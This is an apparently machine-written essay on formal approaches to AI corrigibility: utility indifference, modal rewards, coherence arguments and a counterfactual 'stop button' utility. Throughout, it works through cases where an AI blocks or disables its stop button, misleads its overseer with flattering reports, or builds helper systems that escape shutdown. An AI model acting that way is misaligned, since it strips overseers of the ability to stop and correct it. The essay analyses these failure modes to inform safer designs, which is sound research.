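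In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises "reductive utility", the view behind the full-state objection. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, its utility is a function of those configurations, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Demski points out that if someone cares about beauty, such a function must contain a beauty detector, since the physical description includes only particles. By the same reasoning, a utility function that assigns value to control must contain a detector for wishes and a procedure for changing them.

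His alternative uses axioms due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which attach utility to events. An event is anything the agent can have a belief about, such as "she has control today", and there need be no complete worlds underneath. If A and B cannot both happen, their utilities must fit together as

U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose "she has control and wants it to run" has probability 0.6 and utility 10, while "she has control and wants it to stop" has probability 0.2 and utility 6. Then "she has control" must have utility (6 + 1.2)/0.8 = 9. An agent can start from any of these events without ever having to evaluate a whole universe.

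Demski also thinks requiring utility functions to be computable rules out too much. In his example, a button is worth 10 if someone ever presses it and −10 if nobody ever does. If nobody ever presses it, a program searching an endless record for the press will never finish. "She never loses control" has the same structure, since no finite number of days in control can confirm it. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that she will never lose control, which it can revise as the days pass.

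A reviewer commenting below the essay accepts that an agent's physics may change while its values stay the same, but finds the solution incomplete because the axioms don't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how it revises their utilities when it learns something. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utilities that no computer can calculate.

For control, the proposal removes the need to define a wish in terms of atoms. But "it would have stopped if she had wanted it to" is now an event, and the axioms don't help the agent judge how likely it is. Utility in this framework is also an expectation conditional on an event, the kind of average that led Pearl's patients to avoid the doctor. The agent still needs a causal model to get its probabilities right.

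### Tasks about what the agent could do

The full-state dispute is clearer in reinforcement learning, which separates the state from the laws. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study "modal" tasks, in which the agent's score depends partly on what it could have done. For example, an agent instructed to always be able to return to the start can obey without ever going back. They compare this to the difference between saying that nothing travels faster than light and saying that nothing can.

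An ordinary reward R(s, a) depends on the state and the action. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. Skalse and Abate distinguish two ways an ordinary reward might replace a modal one. The two rewards are contingently equivalent if they rank all policies the same way in one given environment, and robustly equivalent if they do so in every environment.

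Their theorem has two parts. First, in any single environment, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal one, because R◇(s, a, τ) depends only on s and a when τ is fixed. Second, no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a modal reward unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The second part is true by definition, because they call a modal reward vacuous if some ordinary reward matches it in every environment. It matters only if natural modal tasks aren't vacuous, and a small example shows that returning to the start isn't.

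A robot starts in a lobby. It can stay there or enter a storeroom, and once inside it can try the door or wait. In one building the door opens from the inside, but in another it locks behind the robot. The modal reward for entering is 1 if the robot could get back to the lobby and −1 if it couldn't. Everything else earns 0.

| Policy | Total if the door opens from inside | Total if the door locks |
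|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lobby | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the storeroom and wait there | 1 | −1 |

In one building, the modal reward ranks entering above staying, and in the other it reverses that ranking. No ordinary reward can do this because the robot never tries the door, so each policy produces the same states and actions, and therefore the same total ordinary reward, in both buildings. The person with the dead button is in the same position as the robot behind the locked door, since the record of what happened doesn't show what she couldn't have done.

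If the state also included the lock, a single ordinary reward would work for both buildings. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would then have to list every state from which the robot can get back. That requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and reinforcement learning is useful largely because it lets designers set tasks in environments nobody has mapped. Their objection concerns the work involved and doesn't show that the full-state approach is impossible.

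Skalse and Abate's appendix outlines a way for the agent to do the work itself. The designer adds a side task, such as reaching the start, with its own reward and discount factor. While pursuing its main task, the agent also learns V*(s), the best score it could get on the side task from each state. The main reward then depends on V*. For example, the designer can multiply the ordinary reward by tanh(V*), which is zero when V* is zero, so the agent earns nothing for entering a state from which it can't return. Skalse and Abate expect this to work, at least in small environments, but they leave building and testing it to others. They also worry that an agent pursuing its main task may explore too little to learn V* accurately.

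This comes close to a counterfactual objective, but V* measures what the agent could do, whereas control concerns what would happen if the person wanted something else. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in a footnote that their method arguably can't express the instruction never to enter a state where the agent couldn't receive a feedback signal. This instruction is the one most like keeping a stop button connected. They explain that it makes sense only with more than one agent.

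The general definition of a modal reward is broader than this method. Under it, the reward can differ between the working wire and the broken one, since the wire affects τ. But the reward can't depend on whether the AI would halt if the signal arrived, because that depends on the AI's policy, which is not part of τ. In any one environment, a modal reward ranks policies exactly as some ordinary reward does, so the responsiveness proof still applies to it.

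### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Adding detail to outcomes has a drawback, which became clear in a dispute about whether advanced AIs will pursue goals. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will lose out. For example, if someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and another to swap juice for tea, she can end up with the tea she started with and three pence less. Some AI safety researchers concluded from these arguments that advanced AIs will be goal-directed, meaning they will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

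Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denied that this follows. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the first premise holds because an agent's utility function could rate the history it actually produced above every other. If histories are the outcomes, even paying to go round in a circle may be reasonable. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has tricked a customer out of her money by charging her to end up where she began. The customer has no reason to mind, because she wanted the journey.

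The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against him. The most common objection is that the utility functions in his argument are contrived. A function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the agent did only redescribes its behaviour, and we can't use it to predict anything until we know what the agent did. If developers train AIs on results, or if capable agents tend to have simple utility functions, we can expect such functions to be rare. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about how people build AIs and doesn't follow from the axioms.

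If Shah is right, no theorem shows that a coherent AI must resist its stop button, because complying also maximises some utility function. But the proof relies on the kind of utility function that Everitt and colleagues constructed, which only restates the policy the designer already had in mind. The reply is less encouraging for control, because if advanced AIs have simple utility functions over outcomes, the button will matter to them only in proportion to the chance that someone will press it.

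Both sides discuss what an agent does, but its full ranking of policies contains more information. The responsiveness proof rules out some of these rankings. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore meaningful, as long as we first settle what counts as an outcome and then ask how the agent ranks the policies it rejects. The full-state objection allows outcomes to be chosen after the fact, so it is compatible with any preference about control and does not help us choose one.

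### What the reward hypothesis requires

Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples to the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising expected total reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" begins with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite observation histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over the histories so far is always at least as good as the other's. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility u over histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises u. This makes the hypothesis true almost trivially. But the reward may then depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent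 with limited memory may be unable to calculate it.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A mean that t happens first and A follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom says that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

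u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history.

The earlier utility, which is 1 only for a day with both wishes and the right response to each, violates the fifth axiom. Let t be the step "she wants it to run and it runs", let A be "she wants it to stop and it stops", and let B be another step like t. On their own, A and B both have utility 0, since each contains only one wish. But t·A has utility 1 and t·B has utility 0. The left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0 for any discount, so no Markov reward can express this goal.

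Bowling and colleagues leave out control before they introduce any axioms, because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce. Two policies with the same histories are therefore equally good by assumption. They also extend the theorem to goals that a designer sets for a separate agent, using histories that contain the designer's experiences. This doesn't help the person with the dead button, because she can't tell from her experience that it is dead.

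### Ranking the domains

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. None of the 17 uses counterfactual outcomes, so the row for counterfactual outcomes in the table below rests on the argument after the table.

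| What the objective scores | Something it can express about the button | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Each state and action (Markov reward) | Each response should match the current wish | The day should contain both wishes and the right response to each |
| Whole histories | The day should contain both wishes and the right response to each | "Comply" is worth 1, and the other three policies are worth 0 |
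| Counterfactual outcomes | "Comply" is worth 1, and the other three policies are worth 0 | A 95% chance of control is enough, and more adds nothing |
| Whole policies, with a number for each | A 95% chance of control is enough, and more adds nothing | Some rankings in which one aim has absolute priority over another |
| Whole policies, ranked directly | Any ranking at all | Nothing |

The first two rows assume that states contain only the wish and the AI's response, since a full physical state would let even a Markov reward express control. A utility over counterfactual outcomes can express everything a utility over histories can, because it can ignore its extra arguments. It can also express more, because it can depend on whether both equations hold at once. But it is still averaged over background conditions. Subramani and colleagues prove that a utility over histories can't express the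 aim of bringing an outcome to a certain probability and being indifferent to any further increase, because an average that rewards an outcome at all always rewards making it more likely. The same reasoning applies to averages of counterfactual outcomes. A function of whole policies doesn't have this limit. It can also depend on what the AI would do in a fire, even if there is no fire under either wish.

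Subramani and colleagues also consider functions of the whole probability distribution over histories, which are more expressive than utilities over single histories. Such a function can reward "comply" alone if both wishes have some chance of occurring, because the four policies then produce four different distributions. If the person is certain to want the AI to run, "comply" and "always continue" produce the same distribution, so the function must give them the same value. In general, they show that functions of policies can distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach, which functions of distributions can't do.

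Their definition lets the designer write a new objective for each environment. By that standard, Skalse and Abate's modal rewards would be no more expressive than Markov rewards, since she can replace a modal reward with a Markov one in any environment she knows. The ranking therefore measures what she can express when she already knows the environment. We can't use it to determine whether one objective will work in both offices when nobody has checked the wires.

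Greater expressivity also makes an objective harder to write down and pursue. Suppose an AI has two actions in each of 30 situations. A Markov reward that depends on the situation and the action takes 60 numbers. But the AI has more than a billion deterministic policies, and an arbitrary function of policies may need a separate number for each. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is practical to optimise in general, though they didn't study this systematically.

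Step-by-step planning also becomes harder. With a Markov reward, an agent can work out the best action in one state without considering what it would have done in a state it never reached. It can't do this with the utility that assigns 1 to "comply" and 0 to the other three policies, because the value of continuing when the person wants it to run depends on what it would have done if the person had wanted it to stop. If it would have halted, continuing is worth 1 and halting is worth 0. If it wouldn't have halted, both are worth 0.

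This can also stall a learner that improves its policy one situation at a time. Suppose it starts with "defy". Changing only its response to a stop wish gives "always halt", and changing only its response to a run wish gives "always continue". Both are worth 0, so neither change is an improvement, and the learner keeps doing the opposite of what the person wants. To find "comply", it has to change both responses together. That is easy with four policies, but with 30 situations it may have to search through a billion policies.

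## How does a utility over counterfactual wishes work?

An objective that evaluates the person's two possible wishes together can express control, but the agent then can't plan for one situation at a time. The agent can plan this way if the objective scores each wish separately and adds the scores, as a 2021 proposal does. This proposal is easiest to understand by comparison with utility indifference, an older method that tries to produce an AI with no preference about whether anyone switches it off.

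Both methods deal with the same sum. Suppose an AI expects utility S if someone presses its stop button and N if nobody does, and p is the chance of a press. Its expected utility is

pS + (1 − p)N.

If an action raises p by Δ and changes nothing else, the AI's expected utility changes by Δ(S − N). The AI therefore has a motive to influence the button unless S equals N or none of its actions can change p. Utility indifference makes S equal to N, while the 2021 proposal makes p a constant.

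### Making the AI indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose makers don't fully understand its motives. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before turning against people. But Armstrong argues that if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

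His method works without any understanding of the AI's utility function u. Let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives. Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X happens and U₀ the average of the worlds where it doesn't. The new utility of a world ω is

v(ω) = u(ω) − U₁ + U₀ if X happens, and v(ω) = u(ω) if it doesn't.

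Suppose worlds with destruction have an average utility of −50 and worlds with survival average 100. Adding 150 to the utility of every world with destruction makes the averages equal, and Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X then do not depend on how likely X is. He recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant. A person's decision to press a button is less suitable because the AI can influence it.

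Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, adapted the idea to a stop button. In the paper's three-step scenario, the AI acts, then sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. Soares and colleagues want a utility function that gives the AI reason to do five things:

- shut down if someone presses the button,
- make no attempt to prevent a press,
- make no attempt to cause one,
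- build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too,
- pursue its normal goal otherwise.

A fixed payoff for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose the AI's normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.2. The AI could distract the person, which reduces the value of its work by 1 and removes any chance of a press. It could also alarm her, which reduces the value of its work by the same amount and raises the chance to 0.9. If shutting down after a press is worth c, leaving her alone is worth 8 + 0.2c, distracting her 9, and alarming her 0.9 + 0.9c. The AI distracts her if c is below 5 and alarms her if c is above about 10.1. The safe range narrows as manipulation takes less away from the AI's work, and if it takes nothing away, only c = 10 is safe. Even that value is safe only while the AI's work is worth 10. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that wins the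 lottery has more to lose from a press.

They therefore use a payment that adjusts itself. Let U_N be the utility for the normal goal, U_S the utility for shutting down properly, and a₁ the AI's first action. After a press, the AI receives U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of f adds the utility the AI would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. For any first action a₁, the AI's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a₁] with or without a press, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press. After a press, it still shuts down properly because its second action can't affect f.

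The AI also chooses its first action exactly as if it were sure that nobody would press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this "effective disbelief" and treats it as a possible aim of indifference methods, separate from the aim of making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event.

### What indifference fails to secure

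An AI that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that machinery with a working stop link is worth 10 to the normal goal, and machinery without one is worth 10.01. If someone presses the button and the machines keep moving, U_S falls by 1,000. The agent still leaves out the link, because f compensates it for the whole loss. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the method's aims, so this version falls short by that definition. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

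*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the agent to a gambler who must divide $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box she gets, but the casino has promised to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so she puts everything in the red box. The blue box corresponds to the button being pressed, and the agent has just as little reason to put resources into that outcome.

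The agent may also want to press its own button when it gets bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the coin toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. On tails the arm presses the button, and f makes the expected utility 10 in that case too, so the agent builds the arm.

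The agent mistakenly treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin, much as Pearl's patients treated staying at home as evidence of health. If we intervene to keep the button up, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this but left the details to future work. They thought the neglect of the button would be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

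### The stop-button utility

The 2021 proposal comes from tailcalled, an author on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI. It puts counterfactuals into the utility function itself, because control is a causal notion. *Stop button*, whose author didn't know whether the idea was new, gives the formula

U = B(H = stop) + V(H = run).

B is 1 if the AI's button goes down and the AI shuts down, perhaps within a minute, and 0 otherwise. V is the AI's original goal, which may be badly flawed. The AI chooses the policy π with the highest value of

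E[B | do(H = stop), π] + E[V | do(H = run), π].

To calculate this, the AI needs a causal model with a variable that represents the person's wish. It simulates the day twice, resetting that variable to "stop" throughout the first simulation and to "run" throughout the second. *Stop button* suggests building the model in two parts, one for physics and one for people's decisions, that connect only through people's bodies. The AI could then replace the model of the person and leave the physics unchanged. The replacement has to behave like a real person, because an AI that practised only on strange ways of reaching for a button may not recognise ordinary ones.

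"Wants it to stop" is also ambiguous, because she might act on the wish immediately or an hour later. A follow-up by the same author, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, therefore averages each term over a range of ways she might have the wish. It also extends the formula to more than two options. An AI that orders food for a meetup would have one term for people who want pizza, another for people who want chili, and so on. Each term would measure whether those people get the food they want.

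### Blocking, pressing and persuading

An AI with an ordinary goal may have an incentive to block its stop button. Under do(H = run), the person never tries to press the button, so blocking it adds almost nothing to V. Under do(H = stop), blocking it loses all of B. An AI with this utility therefore leaves the button alone and has a reason to repair the button's wire if it breaks.

The size of this reason no longer depends on how likely she is to want the AI stopped, because the designer chooses the weight on each wish. Suppose V is 1 if the AI runs and 0 if it doesn't, and each intervention has weight ½. A compliant AI then scores 1 in the office with the intact wire and 0.5 in the office with the broken one, even if both people are certain to want their AI to run. The button is therefore worth 0.5 whatever the chance of a stop wish, whereas under an ordinary utility it was worth 0.01 when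 that chance was 1 in 100.

Pressing the button without being asked rarely helps the AI either. If she wants it to stop, she will press the button herself, so a press by the AI helps only where she would fail to. If she wants it to run, a press destroys V. The best outcome for the AI is that she can stop it but doesn't need to. *Stop button* allows an exception when the AI can see that she would be unable to press the button even if she wanted to, and describes a press in that case as fairly safe.

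Persuasion has no effect on the wish in either term, because the interventions replace the equation for H. In the earlier example, her button works with probability 0.95 when she wants the AI to stop, and the AI always runs when she wants it to. The table shows the options' new scores, with the two interventions weighted equally.

| What the AI does | Chance it stops under do(H = stop) | Chance it runs under do(H = run) | Score |
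|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Persuades her, then complies | 0.95 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Persuades her, then disables the button | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halts at once, whatever she wants | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repairs the button, then complies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Persuasion no longer has the advantage over honest compliance that it had under the matching utility. Repairing the button is now worth 0.025 whether or not the AI has talked to her first.

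But the first two rows are tied, so the objective does not penalise manipulation, and the AI will mislead her if doing so raises V. Suppose a flattering report would get the AI a second computer, which raises V by 0.02 when she wants the AI to run. The report would then add 0.01 to the weighted score, with no penalty to offset it. *Stop button* acknowledges that V will probably give the AI other reasons to hide its flaws. A footnote raises the possibility of adding a counterfactual in which everyone trusts the AI, but trust is much harder to define than an attempt to press a button.

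For the same reason, the threat of the button does not make the AI behave better. Its actions can't affect her wish in either simulation, so it never reasons that she would want to stop it if it did something terrible. A designer who wants the AI to please people has to put that goal into V.

### The author's scenarios

*Stop button* tests the formula on a list of imagined outcomes, rating each term as high, medium or low. Five of these outcomes show what the formula rewards.

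| Scenario | B if people wanted to stop the AI | V if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is friendly, and nobody shuts it down although they could | High | High |
| The AI is friendly, and people decide it should never stop and destroy the button | Low | High |
| As above, but the AI convinces people that they should keep the button | High | High |
| The AI turns the world into paper clips, and the people who try to stop it as well | Low | High |
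| People stop an AI that makes paper clips, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |

In the first row, B is high even though nobody uses the button, because B measures what would happen if people did want to stop the AI.

The second and third rows show that the AI still has reasons to influence some opinions. The interventions fix only whether people want to stop the AI, not what they think about keeping the button. In the third row, the AI honestly explains why they should keep it, but the formula would also reward an equally effective lie.

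The last row has the same ratings as the first. V is high because the AI's goal was to make paper clips, and B is high because the AI itself stopped. The formula can't correct a bad goal, and it doesn't account for anything the AI started that continues after the AI stops.

### The hidden coin

The formula contains two counterfactuals, but it is mathematically equivalent to something familiar. Imagine a world where a fair coin lands before the day begins, out of the AI's sight. If it shows "stop", the person wants the AI to stop all day, and if it shows "run", she wants it to run all day. Everything else works as usual. The AI's utility is B in the first case and V in the second. Its expected utility in this world is

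½ E[B | do(H = stop), π] + ½ E[V | do(H = run), π],

which is half the original objective and so ranks all policies in the same way. An AI with the stop-button utility therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that believes in the coin. A designer who wants different weights can use a biased coin.

Optimal policies therefore exist under the usual conditions. If there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one has the highest score. Infinite runs require further assumptions, such as bounded and discounted rewards, just as they do with an ordinary utility.

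*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) had already studied a problem of this form, in which two people with different beliefs and goals share one agent. The paper models each person's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state, and combines the two by flipping a weighted coin to choose which process to run. A policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy helps one person without hurting the other, exactly when it is optimal for some weighting of the coin. For the stop button, one "person" cares about B in the world where she wants the AI to stop, and the other cares about V in the world where she wants it to run. With positive weights on both, the AI makes itself easier to stop whenever it can do so without reducing V.

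Standard planning methods apply too. If the agent can see everything except the coin, the problem is a multi-model Markov decision process, where one of several models is true and the agent doesn't know which. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives an algorithm that tracks the joint probability of each model and each state. It can update these probabilities separately for each model because the true model never changes during a run. The algorithm considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, so with a stop button, the state would have to record earlier requests. Otherwise the AI could forget them. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses the same construction, which it calls a hidden mixture, to study how hard planning becomes when an adversary chooses the environment. A mixture of POMDPs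 is also a POMDP, though solving a large one can still take a lot of computation.

The coin also explains how the AI responds to what people do. The AI starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose it sees her reach across the desk. The chance of this is 0.9 if she wants it to stop and 0.01 if she wants it to run, since she might be reaching for her coffee. The probability that the coin shows "stop" rises to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. If halting now earns B = 1 and carrying on earns V = 1, the AI halts.

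But suppose V is worth 100. Carrying on is worth about 0.011 × 100 = 1.1, compared with 0.989 for halting, so the AI waits for better evidence before halting. It may also block the button to guard against accidents. If the button has a 0.01 chance of being pressed by accident when she wants the AI to run, blocking it gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 and loses only the 0.95 that a working button contributes to B. The earlier argument that the AI wouldn't block the button depends on such accidents being rare and V not being much larger than B. Designers therefore have to limit V, which is difficult if V is a goal they don't fully understand.

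The objective is easy to handle because each term involves only one wish. For the same reason, it doesn't use the full expressive power of counterfactual utilities. With a perfect button, complying with the wish scores 1, defying it scores 0, and always halting and always continuing score 0.5 each, so the two responsive policies have the same total score as the two constant ones. Multiplying the terms would reward the AI only when both equations hold, but the average of the product depends on the joint distribution of the two counterfactuals. If each equation holds on half of all days, both might hold on the same half, or they might never hold on the same day.

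### The false belief

This approach is simple, but it makes the AI act on the false belief that a coin has already chosen her wish. Her wish actually depends on what she sees and hears during the day, including what the AI tells her. Utility indifference also relies on a false belief, that nobody will ever press the button. An AI acting on that belief lets the button decay, while one that acts as if a coin has chosen her wish maintains it.

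The AI needn't hold the belief for every purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes agents that learn with one model of the world and plan with another. The designer can edit the planning model to make the agent indifferent to some variable while leaving the learning model accurate. Such an edit is always possible, since the designer could remove all utility from the planning model and make the agent indifferent to everything. It is harder to choose an edit that leaves the agent useful.

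Because of the edit, the AI can learn about the wish from its effects but not from its causes. The forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives an example where the intervention is on the button. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, which determines whether anyone will press the button. It then makes either a paper clip, which adds utility if someone presses the button, or a staple, which adds utility if no one does. The agent could use the coin to choose correctly, but if it plans with interventions on the button, it ignores the coin, because those interventions make the button independent of the coin.

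An AI with the stop-button utility also doesn't infer, before a person reacts, that she probably wants it to stop. If it has just flooded the office, it waits until she says she wants it to stop or reaches for the button. The utility also leaves open how the AI will interpret real people's reactions to what it does.

### Flaws the author concedes

*Stop button* expects the AI to build an elaborate system for watching people. An AI that can't find out what its user wants scores only 0.5, because it must either always run or always halt. With her button it scores 0.975, and a monitor that never missed a wish would add the remaining 0.025. For example, she might trip on the way to the button, so the AI does better if it notices her wish and presses the button for her. *Stop button* doesn't consider this terrible but would prefer an AI less obsessed with the button. People who value their privacy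 may be more concerned, especially since the AI would still have a reason to watch them after they had been content for years.

The AI also has a motive to keep people alive, because someone who has died can't reveal a wish to stop the AI. This is usually welcome, but the formula requires only that people could express the wish and doesn't account for how they feel. In the worst case considered, the AI keeps people alive in conditions worse than death.

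The designer must also decide whose wish counts. The original definition compares a world where some human tries to press the button with one where no human does. Taken literally, this definition lets a single objector anywhere on Earth stop the AI. The designer could instead name one person or count whoever is nearby, but the second option needs a rule for when nobody is nearby, which *Stop button* does not provide.

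The most serious flaw is that the AI has no reason to connect helper systems to the button, because B depends only on whether the AI itself shuts down. If the AI sets up a factory and people then want to stop it, the AI lets them press the button and may even help, but the factory may not be connected to it. This is the same problem as with the heavy machinery, although the stop-button utility does protect the AI's own button.

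Accidental button presses make the problem worse because they give the AI a positive reason to delegate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a falling book hits the button on a day when the person wants the AI to run. A helper without a button would keep working, so building the helper can raise the weighted score by as much as 0.005. Under do(H = stop), the helper doesn't lower the score, because the AI still halts on request.

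The author's tentative remedy is a third term:

U = B(H = stop) + V(H = run) − I(press),

where I measures the AI's impact on the world, and I(press) is the impact it would have if the button were down. The AI would then lose utility for whatever its helpers did after a press. The author admits to not having thought this through, and the term needs a definition of impact that covers a factory's work after the press without also forbidding the AI to leave a half-finished building safe.

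## Are preferences over counterfactuals coherent?

The stop-button utility is coherent because the hidden coin turns it into an ordinary utility. This works only because each of its terms involves a single wish. A utility that rewards the agent when both equations for control hold can't be rewritten this way, since on any given day one of the equations describes something that didn't happen. Some statisticians argue that utilities that depend on things that didn't happen violate the axioms of decision theory.

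An extended utility is well behaved if it passes three tests:

- The preferences it represents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on its own domain.
- It contains ordinary utility as a special case.
- It has an optimal policy, meaning one that scores at least as high as every other.

### Caring about what could have been

*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) starts from two familiar situations. In the first, someone chooses an exciting but risky job over a safe one and then becomes unemployed. Her unemployment may be worse for her because she could have had the safe job. In the second, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal rights to treatment. Bob gets the kidney and Ann dies. Most people would find this less bad if the hospital had tossed a fair coin, because Ann would have received the kidney had the coin landed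 the other way.

The kidney case, which goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, is a problem for ordinary utility. If a is the utility of Ann getting the kidney and b the utility of Bob getting it, a coin toss is worth (a + b)/2. This average can't be higher than both a and b. But someone who cares about fairness prefers the toss to giving either of them the kidney outright.

The calculation assumes what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a version of it in 1952. A coin can't land both heads and tails, so he saw no reason for what one gets on tails to affect one's choice about heads. The philosopher John Broome likewise asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

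Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Samuelson's argument conflates actualism with separability, the condition that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. Someone can reject actualism and accept separability. She may care who would have received the kidney on tails even after the coin lands heads, and still value the two outcomes independently. The stop-button utility has this structure, since it gives weight to a wish the person doesn't have but scores each wish separately. A utility for control also violates separability, because the value of satisfying one equation depends on whether the other holds.

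Broome's solution is to describe outcomes more finely, so that "Ann gets the kidney in a fair lottery" differs from "Ann gets the kidney". Bradley and Stefánsson think this doesn't explain why the lottery is fair, and they find that explanation in the counterfactual. A utility function over the full physical state had a similar gap, since it still had to compute what would happen under each wish. In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) also argues that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to the desirability of facts.

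To make room for counterfactuals, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's theory, the one behind Demski's utility over events. Jeffrey had tried to do this himself and thought the problem was probably unsolvable. Their method replaces each possible world with a list

ω = ⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩,

where w is the actual world and wᵢ is the world that would be actual under supposition i. Statements of fact concern w, and counterfactual statements concern the other entries. The agent has a probability p(ω) and a utility u(ω) for each list, and the desirability of any event A is

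Des(A) = Σ_{ω in A} u(ω) p(ω) / P(A).

This is still Jeffrey's formula, so Bolker's representation theorem for it applies without change.

In the kidney case, we can now assign a utility of 12 to "heads, Bob gets the kidney, and Ann would have got it on tails" and 10 to "heads, Bob gets the kidney, and he would also have got it on tails". If we treat Ann and Bob alike, the coin toss is worth 12 and giving the kidney to either of them outright is worth 10. The toss's utility is still an average over its possible outcomes, but each outcome now includes what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

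Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless deny that such a person maximises expected utility, because they reserve that term for cases where an act's value is the sum of the values of its consequences in each state, weighted by the state's probability. They prove that desirability takes this form only if actualism holds and the facts are statistically independent of what would happen if the facts were different. It is implausible that rationality requires this independence. If a prize is in one of two boxes and you open an empty one, you know that you would have found the prize in the other. Similarly, a person who sees that her wire has snapped learns what would happen if she wanted the AI to stop.

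### The deadlier gun

Some statisticians have proposed building the medical principle of "do no harm" into utility functions, so that a death caused by a new treatment would count for more than a life saved by it. To say that the treatment caused a death, we have to know that the patient would have lived without it, so the utility depends on both potential outcomes.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) tests this idea on a player who must fire one of two guns at himself. Each gun holds one bullet, but the usual gun has six chambers and the alternative has seven, so the chances of survival are 5/6 and 6/7. Switching to the alternative earns half a point if it saves the player's life and loses a whole point if it kills him when the usual gun would have spared him. If the results of the two guns are independent, there are four cases.

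| Would survive with six chambers | Would survive with seven | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30/42 | 0 |
| No | No | 1/42 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Yes | No | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score for switching is

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = 1/14 − 5/42 = −1/21.

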